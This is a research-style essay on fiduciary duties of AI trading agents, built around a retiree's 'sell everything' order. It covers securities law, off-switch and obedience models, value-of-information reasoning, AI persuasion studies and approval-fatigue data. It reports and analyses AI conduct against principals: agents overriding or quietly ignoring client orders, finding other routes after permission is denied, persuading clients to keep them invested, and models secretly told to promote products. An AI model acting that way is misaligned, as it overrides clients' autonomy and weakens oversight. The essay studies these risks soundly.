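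A firm with the power to trade without a customer's approval can also owe that customer a duty. Robinhood also owns a registered adviser that manages portfolios. Clients who sign its advisory agreement give it "full authority to buy, sell, or otherwise effect transactions" without their approval, according to Robinhood. If Ana used that service, the adviser would owe her a fiduciary duty for the same kind of trade that an agent might make at her own risk.

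### When does a suggestion become advice?

Under American law, whether Robinhood counts as an investment adviser depends on what it does, not on what it calls its product. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. It exempts brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage work and who receive no special compensation for it. In 2019 the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account falls outside that exemption.

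A broker that stays within the exemption still has to meet Regulation Best Interest when it makes a recommendation. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the SEC asks whether it could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors the message to one customer, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation.

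By these tests, the same agent could be giving advice in one message and not in the next.

| What the customer types | Who picks the investment? | Does the reply look like advice? |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy $200 of Ford stock." | The customer | No. |
| "Buy $100 of this share whenever it falls 2% in a day." | The customer, in advance | No, if the agent only applies her rule. |
| "What risks am I exposed to?" | Nobody yet | It depends on whether the answer points her towards a trade. |
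| "Build me a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry." | The agent | Yes. |
| "Should I sell everything?" | The agent, if she follows its answer | Yes, especially if it has read her holdings. |

On a help page for customers who connect outside agents, *Agentic Trading overview*, Robinhood suggests a request very like the fourth one and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". That is true in the sense that the customer can approve or reject what the agent picked, but a client with a non-discretionary account can do the same with her adviser's picks, and the adviser still owes her a duty. M1 accepts that it is advising its clients even though they make every trade themselves. An approval button is a useful safeguard, but the customer is still getting a recommendation. With approvals off, she might first hear of a company when she reads on her statement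 that she owns shares in it.

How customers pay also matters. Roberts reports that Robinhood will offer one cheaper model free until the end of 2026 and otherwise charge customers by how much text the models process. The SEC's staff have long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, so this charge could count even if Robinhood called it the price of computing power. A separate charge for a service that picks shares also looks more like payment for advice than an ordinary commission does.

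### A newsletter, the internet or a friend

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and sees a customer who follows an agent's suggestion as being in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. The Advisers Act does allow some advice to be given without anyone owing a fiduciary duty. The main authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Lowe v. SEC*.

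Christopher Lowe published investment newsletters. The SEC revoked his company's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money, and then sued to stop the newsletters. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine publications "of general and regular circulation", and his newsletters gave every subscriber the same commentary. The exclusion would apply as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal".

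An agent that reads Ana's account and answers her at midnight on the day of a crash gives personal advice, and that advice has no general circulation. A daily market summary that an AI system wrote once and sent to every customer would be much closer to Lowe's newsletter. So would most of what Ana could find on the internet, because the writers know nothing about her $340,000.

The comparison with a friend fails for other reasons. A friend is not in the business of giving advice and does not charge for it. A friend also can't place the customer's trade and doesn't own a brokerage that earns money from it.

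Robinhood has a better argument when customers bring their own agents. If Ana connects her account to a general chatbot she already pays for, Robinhood did not choose the chatbot and may never see what she asks it. Robinhood is then in a similar position to a broker that accepts orders from a customer's nephew under a power of attorney.

The agent inside the app is different, because Robinhood selects the models on offer, supplies the tools and advertises the result. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, pre-release terms for employees testing the product, described the agent as a "first-party experience" powered by another company's model. Under those terms, the agent kept a memory of the user's holdings and earlier conversations to personalize its behaviour. They also stated that the agent was not an investment adviser and that Robinhood did not author or endorse its responses. Terms for customers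 may differ, but a firm that personalizes its answers will struggle to argue that they are like a web page.

It also matters little that another company wrote the model. M1 also buys its models from outside, and a robo-adviser could not escape its duties by licensing its algorithm from a software company.

Robinhood's remaining argument is that customers supply the strategy and agents only carry it out. That is true when a customer tells the agent to buy Ford, but not when a customer asks it to build a portfolio. A firm cannot know in advance which kind of request a customer will make. It could treat every conversation as possible advice, or it could stop the agent from choosing investments, which would remove much of the product's appeal. Both options are costly, and the annuity research suggests that a stricter duty would keep some firms out of the market, though it might also improve customers'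 returns.

### What regulators have said

In June 2026, before the in-app agents existed, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) put 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They asked whether a broker is relieved of any of its obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest, when a customer chooses to use an outside agent. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether whoever provides or controls an agent must act in the user's best interest. The group noted that AI companies had so far worked "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" and encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn proposal on predictive analytics.

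The letter asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August. The lack of a public reply is weak evidence of what the SEC thinks, since agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or not at all.

Atkins had already set out a general approach in May. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he praised the SEC's flexibility towards electronic trading in the 1990s. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that he did not want to dictate which models firms use, but that he told them to expect scrutiny of how they govern and explain their models. According to elmerdata.ai, he also said that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy.

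The blogger pointed out that this principle does not settle who deployed an agent when a broker provides the account, a developer supplies the model and the customer connects the two. The answer is easier for Robinhood's September product, because the broker put the agent in its own app and it is hard to see who else deployed it.

FINRA has been more specific about precautions. Its 2026 oversight report, described in The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, treats agents as a new area of risk and suggests that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where a human needs to be involved. Robinhood's dedicated accounts and default approvals are safeguards of this kind. Its statement that it does not monitor or audit agents is harder to reconcile with the advice to track them, at least for agents in its own app. But FINRA's annual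 reports do not create new rules, so a broker would not break one by ignoring these suggestions.

European law classifies a firm's service more by what the firm does for the customer than by the product involved. Under MiFID II, a firm gives investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation, meaning one it presents as suitable for the customer or bases on her circumstances. If it trades for her at its own discretion under a mandate, it is managing her portfolio, which is a separate regulated service. An agent that designed a portfolio based on Ana's holdings and bought it without asking her could be providing both services. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

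Britain uses much the same definitions, and the FCA has said it does not plan separate rules for AI. In January 2026 it launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services. Since April 2026 it has also let authorised firms offer "targeted support". Firms can use this to suggest a course of action to a group of customers with similar circumstances, without the full inquiry that individual advice requires. An agent might tell Ana what tends to suit people within five years of retirement who hold most of their savings in shares.

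Under the British rules, it also matters less whether an agent gives advice. A broker that offered Robinhood's agents to retail customers in Britain would owe those customers the Consumer Duty even if nothing the agents wrote counted as a recommendation. The broker would have to avoid causing foreseeable harm, including harm from an agent that misreads instructions.

### Can anyone owe a duty for what software does?

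Some lawyers object that a tool cannot owe anybody loyalty. The Restatement of Agency supports them by treating a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not a legal agent. This rules out suing the software, but it leaves open whose instrument the software is. The software's mistakes are Ana's if she is the user, or Robinhood's if the company is using it to serve her.

*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the law firm ZwillGen, proposes that duties should follow control. The model's developer controls its basic behaviour, while the firm that offers it controls its permissions, goals and updates. The customer controls little beyond her consent and rarely sees what the system is built to achieve. Under this approach, the broker would bear most of the responsibility for an in-app agent.

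Assigning the duty to a human supervisor would achieve little. ZwillGen imagines one adviser who nominally oversees 10,000 accounts. At one minute per account, she would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to review them all once, and an agent can trade many times in an account before she gets to it.

Developers are a harder case because they are remote from the customer. The company that trained a model may have sold it to a broker, a hospital and a games studio, and it knows nothing about Ana's plan to retire at 65. ZwillGen responds with an example from American pension law. Under ERISA, the statute that governs workplace retirement plans, a company becomes a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretionary control over a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, even if it has never dealt with the plan's members.

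That test is useful, but it may apply less widely than ZwillGen suggests. A developer that only supplies a model to M1 neither controls clients' money nor advises them under its own name, and M1 has already accepted the duty. A developer that sold a trading agent directly to the public would come much closer to owing that duty. Customers are least protected in between, as when Ana connects a general chatbot to her brokerage account. The broker did not choose the chatbot, and the chatbot's developer did not design it to manage her savings, so each can say the other is responsible.

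Duties to different customers can also conflict. Suppose 2,000 people each hold 500 shares in a small company, and their agents, all running on the same model, place orders on the same morning to sell all one million shares. If only 200,000 normally change hands in a day, the customers whose agents sell first will get better prices than the rest. A human adviser with many clients handles the same problem by adopting a fair procedure for dividing up trades. A broker that ran the agents could do this too, but a developer could not do it without seeing the orders.

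Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents in *Governing AI Agents*. Much of the existing work in those fields concerns human agents who shirk or enrich themselves. Kolt notes that AI agents are more likely to go wrong by misunderstanding a goal or pursuing it in a way nobody wanted than by acting out of self-interest. The usual remedies are therefore much less effective. A broker can motivate a human trader with a bonus for good results or the threat of dismissal, but these incentives do not work on software, which may also act too fast for anyone to watch.

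If Kolt is right, the duty of care deserves at least as much attention as the duty of loyalty, although the firm behind an agent may still have conflicts of interest, as Schwab did.

Erickson (2026) argues that a system designed to advise creates fiduciary-like duties. An advantage of focusing on design is that the duties don't depend on the label in the contract. A firm invites customers to rely on its software when it gives the software a name, has it remember their finances and lets it confidently answer "Should I sell?" But nearly every general chatbot now has these features, including those whose makers never meant them to manage anyone's savings.

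### Building loyalty into the agent

Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross, both at MIT, want engineers to build fiduciary standards into the models. The abstract of their paper *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), sets out a research agenda covering normative frameworks, compliance modules, and regulation that officials and developers design together.

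A compliance module could be a separate program that checks each proposed trade before it executes. It might block an agent from buying a leveraged fund for a client who needs her money next year. M1 says it already limits what its models may recommend and scores their answers for accuracy, suitability and compliance before each release. Checks like these work best for rules that programmers can write in advance. An agent could not use them to determine whether Ana's order to sell reflects a new objective or temporary distress.

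Others have proposed "loyal agents", which would serve their users ahead of the companies that make or host them. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, has worked on the idea with researchers at Stanford. ZwillGen's version, the "digital fiduciary", would require software to treat loyalty as a fixed constraint when a firm uses it in place of a professional, and would make someone behind it legally answerable. Lawmakers could instead widen product liability so that a "defect" includes a design that foreseeably betrays the user. ZwillGen doubts that this would be as effective, because product law is better at preventing injury than disloyalty.

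ZwillGen also warns that nobody can audit loyalty by looking at outcomes, as they might audit accuracy. That is true of a single recommendation, but software allows a test that would be impossible with a human adviser. An examiner could give an agent the same client twice, changing only what the broker earns on uninvested cash. If the agent recommends 5% in cash when the broker earns nothing and 15% when the broker earns one percentage point, the broker's income has affected the advice. The examiner would have to run many pairs, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The test can reveal only the conflicts that the examiner thinks to test for.

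## When should an agent obey, ask or refuse?

Even a perfectly loyal agent would not know why Ana typed "sell everything", so it has to choose whether to obey, ask or refuse before it knows what she wants. Decision theory handles such choices by giving each possible reason for her instruction a probability and each outcome a value.

### Putting numbers on the order

Suppose selling would leave Ana $10,000 better off than holding if she has a good reason, and $20,000 worse off if she is panicking. Call the probability that she has a good reason *p*. If holding counts as zero, then on average:

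*value of obeying* = 10,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*)

Obeying the instruction to sell is better on average than holding only when *p*, the probability that the sale is justified, is above two-thirds, because a mistaken sale loses twice as much as a justified one gains. If *p* is one-half, obeying loses $5,000 on average.

An agent that can ask has a better option. Suppose a question costs Ana $200 in time and irritation. If her answer settles the matter, the agent sells only when she has a good reason. At even odds that she has one, asking is worth $5,000 on average, or $4,800 after the cost of the question. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, the agent makes a justified sale in 40% of cases and a mistaken one in 10%. Asking is then worth $4,000 − $2,000 − $200, or $1,800.

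| Chance that she has a good reason | Obey | Hold | Ask, if her answer is always right | Ask, if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$11,000 | $0 | $2,800 | −$600 |
| 50% | −$5,000 | $0 | $4,800 | $1,800 |
| 70% | $1,000 | $0 | $6,800 | $4,200 |
| 90% | $7,000 | $0 | $8,800 | $6,600 |

If answers are right 80% of the time, asking is the best choice when *p* is between 35% and about 88%. Above that range, the agent should sell without asking, because wrong answers would stop too many justified sales.

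The value of asking also depends on the question. If the agent asked Ana whether she was panicking, she would probably say no, so it would learn more by asking when she needs the money and what for.

Waiting for an answer can remove most of the benefit of a payment. Suppose Ana can't answer until tomorrow, and paying a day late for her sister's half of the house would cost her $6,000 of the $10,000 benefit. If her answer is right 80% of the time and there is a 50% chance that obeying is right, asking is worth −$600, so holding is better. If that chance is 70%, asking is worth $840, but obeying is worth more. Asking is best only when the chance is between about 58% and 69%. An agent that gets its answer within a minute avoids this problem.

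The table also leaves out any harm from the refusal itself. If Ana would pay $5,000 to keep control of her own money, refusing is worth −$5,000, and an agent that cannot ask should then obey whenever the odds are better than even.

The same arithmetic supports much more caution about fraud. Suppose Ana now orders a transfer of the whole $340,000. If a fraudster is behind it, she loses everything, while blocking a genuine payment would cost her $20,000. The agent should let the payment through only if it is at least 94% sure that it is genuine. Asking Ana is also less useful, because a fraudster may have told her what to answer. The Philipps' caller, for example, persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. Checking who owns the receiving account would be more reliable.

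Researchers call the benefit of asking the "value of information", an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work published in 1956 and 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues adapted the idea for AI agents in *Value of Information* (2026). Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best rules they tuned by hand, such as asking whenever the agent's confidence fell below a set level. A fixed confidence level works badly for Ana because an agent that is 80% sure of her wishes should buy $20 of a fund without asking, but should perhaps ask before selling $180,000 of shares.

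*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting first can be better than asking when the user can easily correct the result. Ana could cancel a change to next month's savings plan. A completed sale is harder to correct, since she may owe tax on it and have to pay more to buy the asset back.

Asking the user can also resolve only some kinds of uncertainty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites work that separates uncertainty about what a user wants from uncertainty in a model's predictions. Ana can tell the agent about the house, but she can't predict share prices any better than it can.

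### Why an uncertain agent should defer

The agent in this example asks because it might be wrong about Ana. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns that idea into a general argument about when a machine should accept human control. In the game, a robot's only goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and let the person stop it, or switch itself off.

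Suppose Ana's agent plans to keep her shares despite her order to sell. It can keep them without telling her, tell her the plan and let her decide, or drop the plan and sell. Compared with selling, keeping the shares gains $20,000 if she is panicking and loses $10,000 if she has a good reason to sell. If the two are equally likely, keeping them without telling her gains $5,000 on average. If the agent tells her and she decides correctly, she stops it only when she has a good reason to sell, and the average gain rises to $10,000.

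Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly. It gains by deferring whenever it thinks its action could either help or harm her, but the gain shrinks as it becomes surer which. If the agent were 95% sure that Ana was panicking, keeping the shares would be worth $18,500 on average, and deferring to her would be worth $19,000.

The argument for deferring weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the agent thinks the odds are even, Ana has to decide correctly only two-thirds of the time for deferring to be worthwhile. If the agent is 95% sure, she has to be right more than 97% of the time. So a confident agent with a fallible client has little reason to defer, which is worrying if its confidence is misplaced.

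When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the gain from deferring has a simple form:

*gain* = *σ*² × *E*[*π*′] − |*μ*| × *P*(correction)

Here *μ* is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and *σ*² is its uncertainty about that estimate. *E*[*π*′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as it gets better for her. *P*(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring therefore helps when the robot is unsure and her choices reflect her interests. If her choices were unrelated to her interests, the first term would be zero, leaving only the loss from overruling.

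The paper's example of such a person is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red off switch. Ana is very different, because she can understand what a sale might cost and knows things that the agent doesn't. But the model's description of human error may not fit her. In the model, people err mostly when little is at stake, whereas fear in a falling market probably grows with the size of the loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of belief and error and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics, but someone would still have to estimate them for Ana.

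Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes ineffective, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve the problem by making an agent as unsure as possible. In their game, the robot can learn only from the person's decision, but an agent that can read Ana's bank records might investigate first and consult her afterwards, if at all.

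### What the agent leaves out

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to carry out each one. Each order is for an action with several features. The person gives each feature a fixed weight, which the robot is not told but can estimate from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

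An obedient robot follows all of its user's orders, even the mistaken ones. The alternative is a robot that uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature of her options, then picks the option that best fits the estimate. If she has chosen the cheaper of two similar funds nine times and orders the more expensive one the tenth time, the robot can treat that order as a mistake.

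Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot of this kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never errs. A person who errs more has more to gain eventually, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because each order is weaker evidence.

This is a good argument for disobedience, but it depends on the robot's list of features being complete. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from that list in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, since the robot became more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that simply followed orders.

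Suppose Ana's agent describes funds only by expected return, risk and fees. She orders it to swap one fund for another with the same return and risk but a higher fee, because the new fund holds no tobacco companies. No set of preferences about return, risk and fees could make that her best choice, so the agent would conclude that she had made a mistake and keep the cheaper fund. It should instead treat the order as evidence that its list may leave out something she cares about.

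Milli and colleagues propose a test based on this idea. The robot obeys the first several orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its list of features is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

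An agent could use the test for Ana's routine orders, but it would learn little about how she behaves in a crash. Most panic sellers in Elkind and colleagues' study did it only once, so an agent might have to judge a client's panic with no earlier one to learn from. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". For Ana's agent, that means asking her about an order it cannot explain.

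In both models, the agent's only goal is to benefit the person, and there is no firm with interests of its own. A company that earns $850 a year from Ana's account therefore cannot use these models to justify keeping her invested.

### A more patient adviser

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how engineers could build a system that meets a fiduciary's legal duties. The designer would first establish the context in which the system operates, identify its principals and assess their best interests. If there are several principals, the designer must also decide how to combine their interests. The designer would then align the system with those interests and apply the standard of care that the context requires.

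Benthall and Shekman distinguish two legal models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the principal's directions. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it to serve the principal. They prefer the second model for AI because no instruction can cover everything a complex system might do, and because the system's own design can manipulate what people ask for. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

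The example does not support a general power to override instructions, because the provider still removes the message from the inbox and keeping a copy barely inconveniences the user. A financial agent can seldom offer the same protection. It could sell Ana's shares and offer to buy them back the next day, but it could not guarantee the same price.

Benthall and Shekman also suggest how an agent could improve on a client's choices while keeping her goals. The agent would infer from her behaviour what she values and how heavily she discounts the future. It would then make recommendations based on the same values but a lower discount rate.

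Suppose Ana expects that keeping her shares would give her an extra $15,000 in four years, and that she would pay $3,000 a year, starting now, to avoid the worry of holding them. If she values each year at 90% of the one before, the $15,000 is worth about $9,840 to her today and avoiding the worry is worth about $10,320, so she should sell. If the agent raises the 90% to 97%, without changing how much she dislikes worry or likes money, the figures become about $13,280 and $11,470, and it recommends holding.

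But how patient to be is itself a value judgment. A large part of Ana's decision is how much comfort to give up now for a richer old age, so an agent that picks the discount rate makes much of the decision for her. A woman of 61 with a serious illness may have good reasons to care less about the year she turns 85.

The agent may also be unable to tell impatience from other motives. As Benthall and Shekman acknowledge, many different sets of values can explain the same behaviour, and the agent has to assume or estimate the discount rate too. Ana's order fits a client who cares little about the future just as well as one who cares a great deal about it but finds worry very hard to bear.

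The proposal is easier to defend when a client's own choices conflict over time. Many people would pay more to avoid a delay from today to tomorrow than to avoid a one-day delay a year from now. An agent could point out such an inconsistency to Ana, but that would not settle whether her earlier or later self has more authority. It could also show her both calculations and let her say which discount rate better fits her preferences.

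### Agreement by persuasion

To resolve a conflict between its advice and Ana's instruction, an agent can change the advice or talk her into changing the instruction. If it talks her into the change, its records will show a client who received good advice and freely followed it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

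Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find a flaw in each. Four of them would work like this for Ana:

| What the agent tries to satisfy | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It may pay to change her preferences early, to ones that are easier to satisfy. |
| Her preferences at the end of the year | The agent can use the whole year to persuade her that it was right. |
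| Her preferences when she signed up | The agent ignores anything she has learned since. |
| Every version of her preferences, acting only where none of them would rather it did nothing | It may never find anything it is allowed to do. |

The danger is greater because current AI systems are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale, AI systems moved people's views on British policy 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

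The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited one to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Ana might therefore give in because the agent makes many arguments for holding, whether or not they are good.

These experiments concerned politics and charity, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on investing. People divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either read cards that favoured one of the funds or talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been secretly told to promote one. The conversations were more likely than the cards to reverse people's preference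 between the funds and to get them to stake a small real bonus on their choice. On both measures, a version of the model told not to deceive anyone was about as effective as one told to use manipulative tactics. A ban on lying would therefore not be enough to protect Ana from a firm that wanted her to hold.

Staying silent or neutral isn't always safer than correcting a misconception. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people talked with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. When the chatbot was told to correct the misconception, belief in it fell by about 49 points on a 200-point scale, compared with a control group that did an unrelated task. When it was told only to discuss the misconception, 27.6% of people came to believe it more firmly, compared with 10.8% of the control group. In a separate experiment, the effect of correction was still detectable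 ten days later. The study measured beliefs, not trades, so it cannot show whether anyone would have sold fewer shares.

An agent should therefore firmly correct a false report about Ana's fund company. It has much less reason to argue hard against her forecast that shares will fall further or her wish for a steadier balance. On those points it could briefly give the main consideration on each side and then accept her decision. Firms should avoid rewarding an agent for the share of clients who withdraw their orders, since persuasion would raise that share whether or not it helped them.

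Conflicts of interest make this worse. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a duty of loyalty should stop developers from putting user retention ahead of users' welfare. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that a fiduciary agent with a conflict could also decline to serve. A firm that loses its fee when Ana leaves could show her a fixed screen of facts instead of having its agent argue with her.

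### Controls and their costs

Firms can build some of these ideas into an agent's settings, so that it does not have to judge each client's state of mind.

The most common control is to have the agent ask for confirmation before it acts, as Robinhood's does by default. This fails if the client approves everything. In the worked example, if the odds are even and the client always clicks yes, the agent asks and then obeys, at a loss of $5,200 including the cost of the question.

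The best evidence of approval by habit comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic presented the data to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work, but an independent study found a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer detailed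 comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

An agent should therefore ask rarely, and more often about plans than about single steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests reserving the strongest confirmations for actions that are hard to undo. Ana might approve her yearly plan once, and the agent would then ask her again only before selling a large holding or sending money to a new account.

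Spending limits protect a client who has stopped reading requests. If Ana's agent could sell no more than $34,000 a day, a misreading or a panic could not empty her account overnight, but raising $300,000 for the house would take nine days. The limit also has to cover other actions that have the same effect as selling. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission, and an agent that could not sell Ana's shares might buy a fund that gains when shares fall. Ten small sales can also add up to one large one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that shows the cumulative consequences of a series of requests, which would make such a total easier to notice.

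A cooling-off period gives fear time to pass, but it exposes the client to the market. With an annual volatility of 16%, $180,000 of shares typically moves up or down by about $4,000 over five trading days, and by more in a crash. A delay carries much less market risk if it applies only to money leaving the account, where it also does most to stop fraud. The legal holds that brokers and banks already use require a reason to suspect wrongdoing, whereas Ana could choose this delay for herself.

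A few days may be too short for persuasion to wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the average effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but nobody measured how much of it faded in the first week. The agent should leave Ana alone until it asks again, because sending her arguments during the wait would give it five more days to change her mind.

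Standing mandates reduce the number of questions the agent has to ask. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that let people set lasting rules for an AI agent. Thirteen of its 16 participants said they normally clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests. With the new system, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests. They mostly wrote rules of the form "never do this" or "only do that". Ana could write, "Only send money to accounts in my name." The study was small and did not involve money, but rules like these are easy for software to apply. However, they can become outdated, and Ana's rule would block the payment to her sister. An expiry date would make her reconsider each rule in a calm month, which would take a few minutes a year.

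Finally, the agent can refer an unusual order to a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that human reviewers have enough expertise, be well rested and not benefit from what they approve. An adviser whose bonus depends on clients not withdrawing their money would therefore be a poor choice to call Ana.

Referral costs less than constant supervision because few clients need it. About three in 1,000 households made a panic sale in October 2008, so a firm with a million clients might expect 3,000 such orders in a similar month. At 20 minutes each, the calls would take 1,000 hours. If they all came in one week, the firm would need 25 trained people working full time on them. An ordinary month would require only about a third of those hours. A firm that staffed for the ordinary month would leave many clients waiting in a crash, when the delay could cost them most.

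## What are today's AI models told to do, and what do they do?

Trading limits, waiting periods and human reviewers still leave many decisions to the language model inside an agent, and brokers rarely train that model themselves. M1, for example, buys models from suppliers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including when a person's request seems to conflict with her interests.

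Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) to train Claude, its family of models, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version came out on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a post explaining the changes.

Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

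### What Ana asks for and what she is after

The constitution's main authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, write that being helpful means more than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want Claude to consider five things, which in Ana's case might be:

- her immediate desire, which is to have her money in cash today
- her final goal, such as retiring at 65
- standards she would expect without mentioning them, such as not running up an avoidable tax bill
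- her autonomy, or her right to make decisions about her own life
- her long-term wellbeing.

Askell and Carlsmith mostly use examples from programming. If someone asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the person wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it that way. By the same reasoning, Claude should tell Ana that selling could put her retirement at risk, then sell if she still wants to.

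The constitution also asks Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". One test is whether a person would endorse relying on Claude if she thought about it. Ana might be happy never to learn how to rebalance a portfolio, just as many people who ask for code don't want to learn to write it. She would probably be less happy with an agent that got her into the habit of checking her balance every hour.

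Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid faults such as adding unnecessary warnings, answering financial questions poorly out of excessive caution, and asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. But they don't want it to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if someone asks it to.

OpenAI has organised its new Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI wants its models to understand what people mean and value as well as what they type.

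This could give a model a lot of room to reinterpret an order, but the Spec limits that room. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, summarizes the policy as warning people that their choice is foolish and then letting them make it.

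The two companies differ more in method than in what they would have an agent do for Ana. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude and use few strict rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argue that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and thinks the latest revision widened the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

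In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when the Spec, developers and users disagree, even if some people would object to the outcome. OpenAI says it chose this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

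### What the broker may restrict

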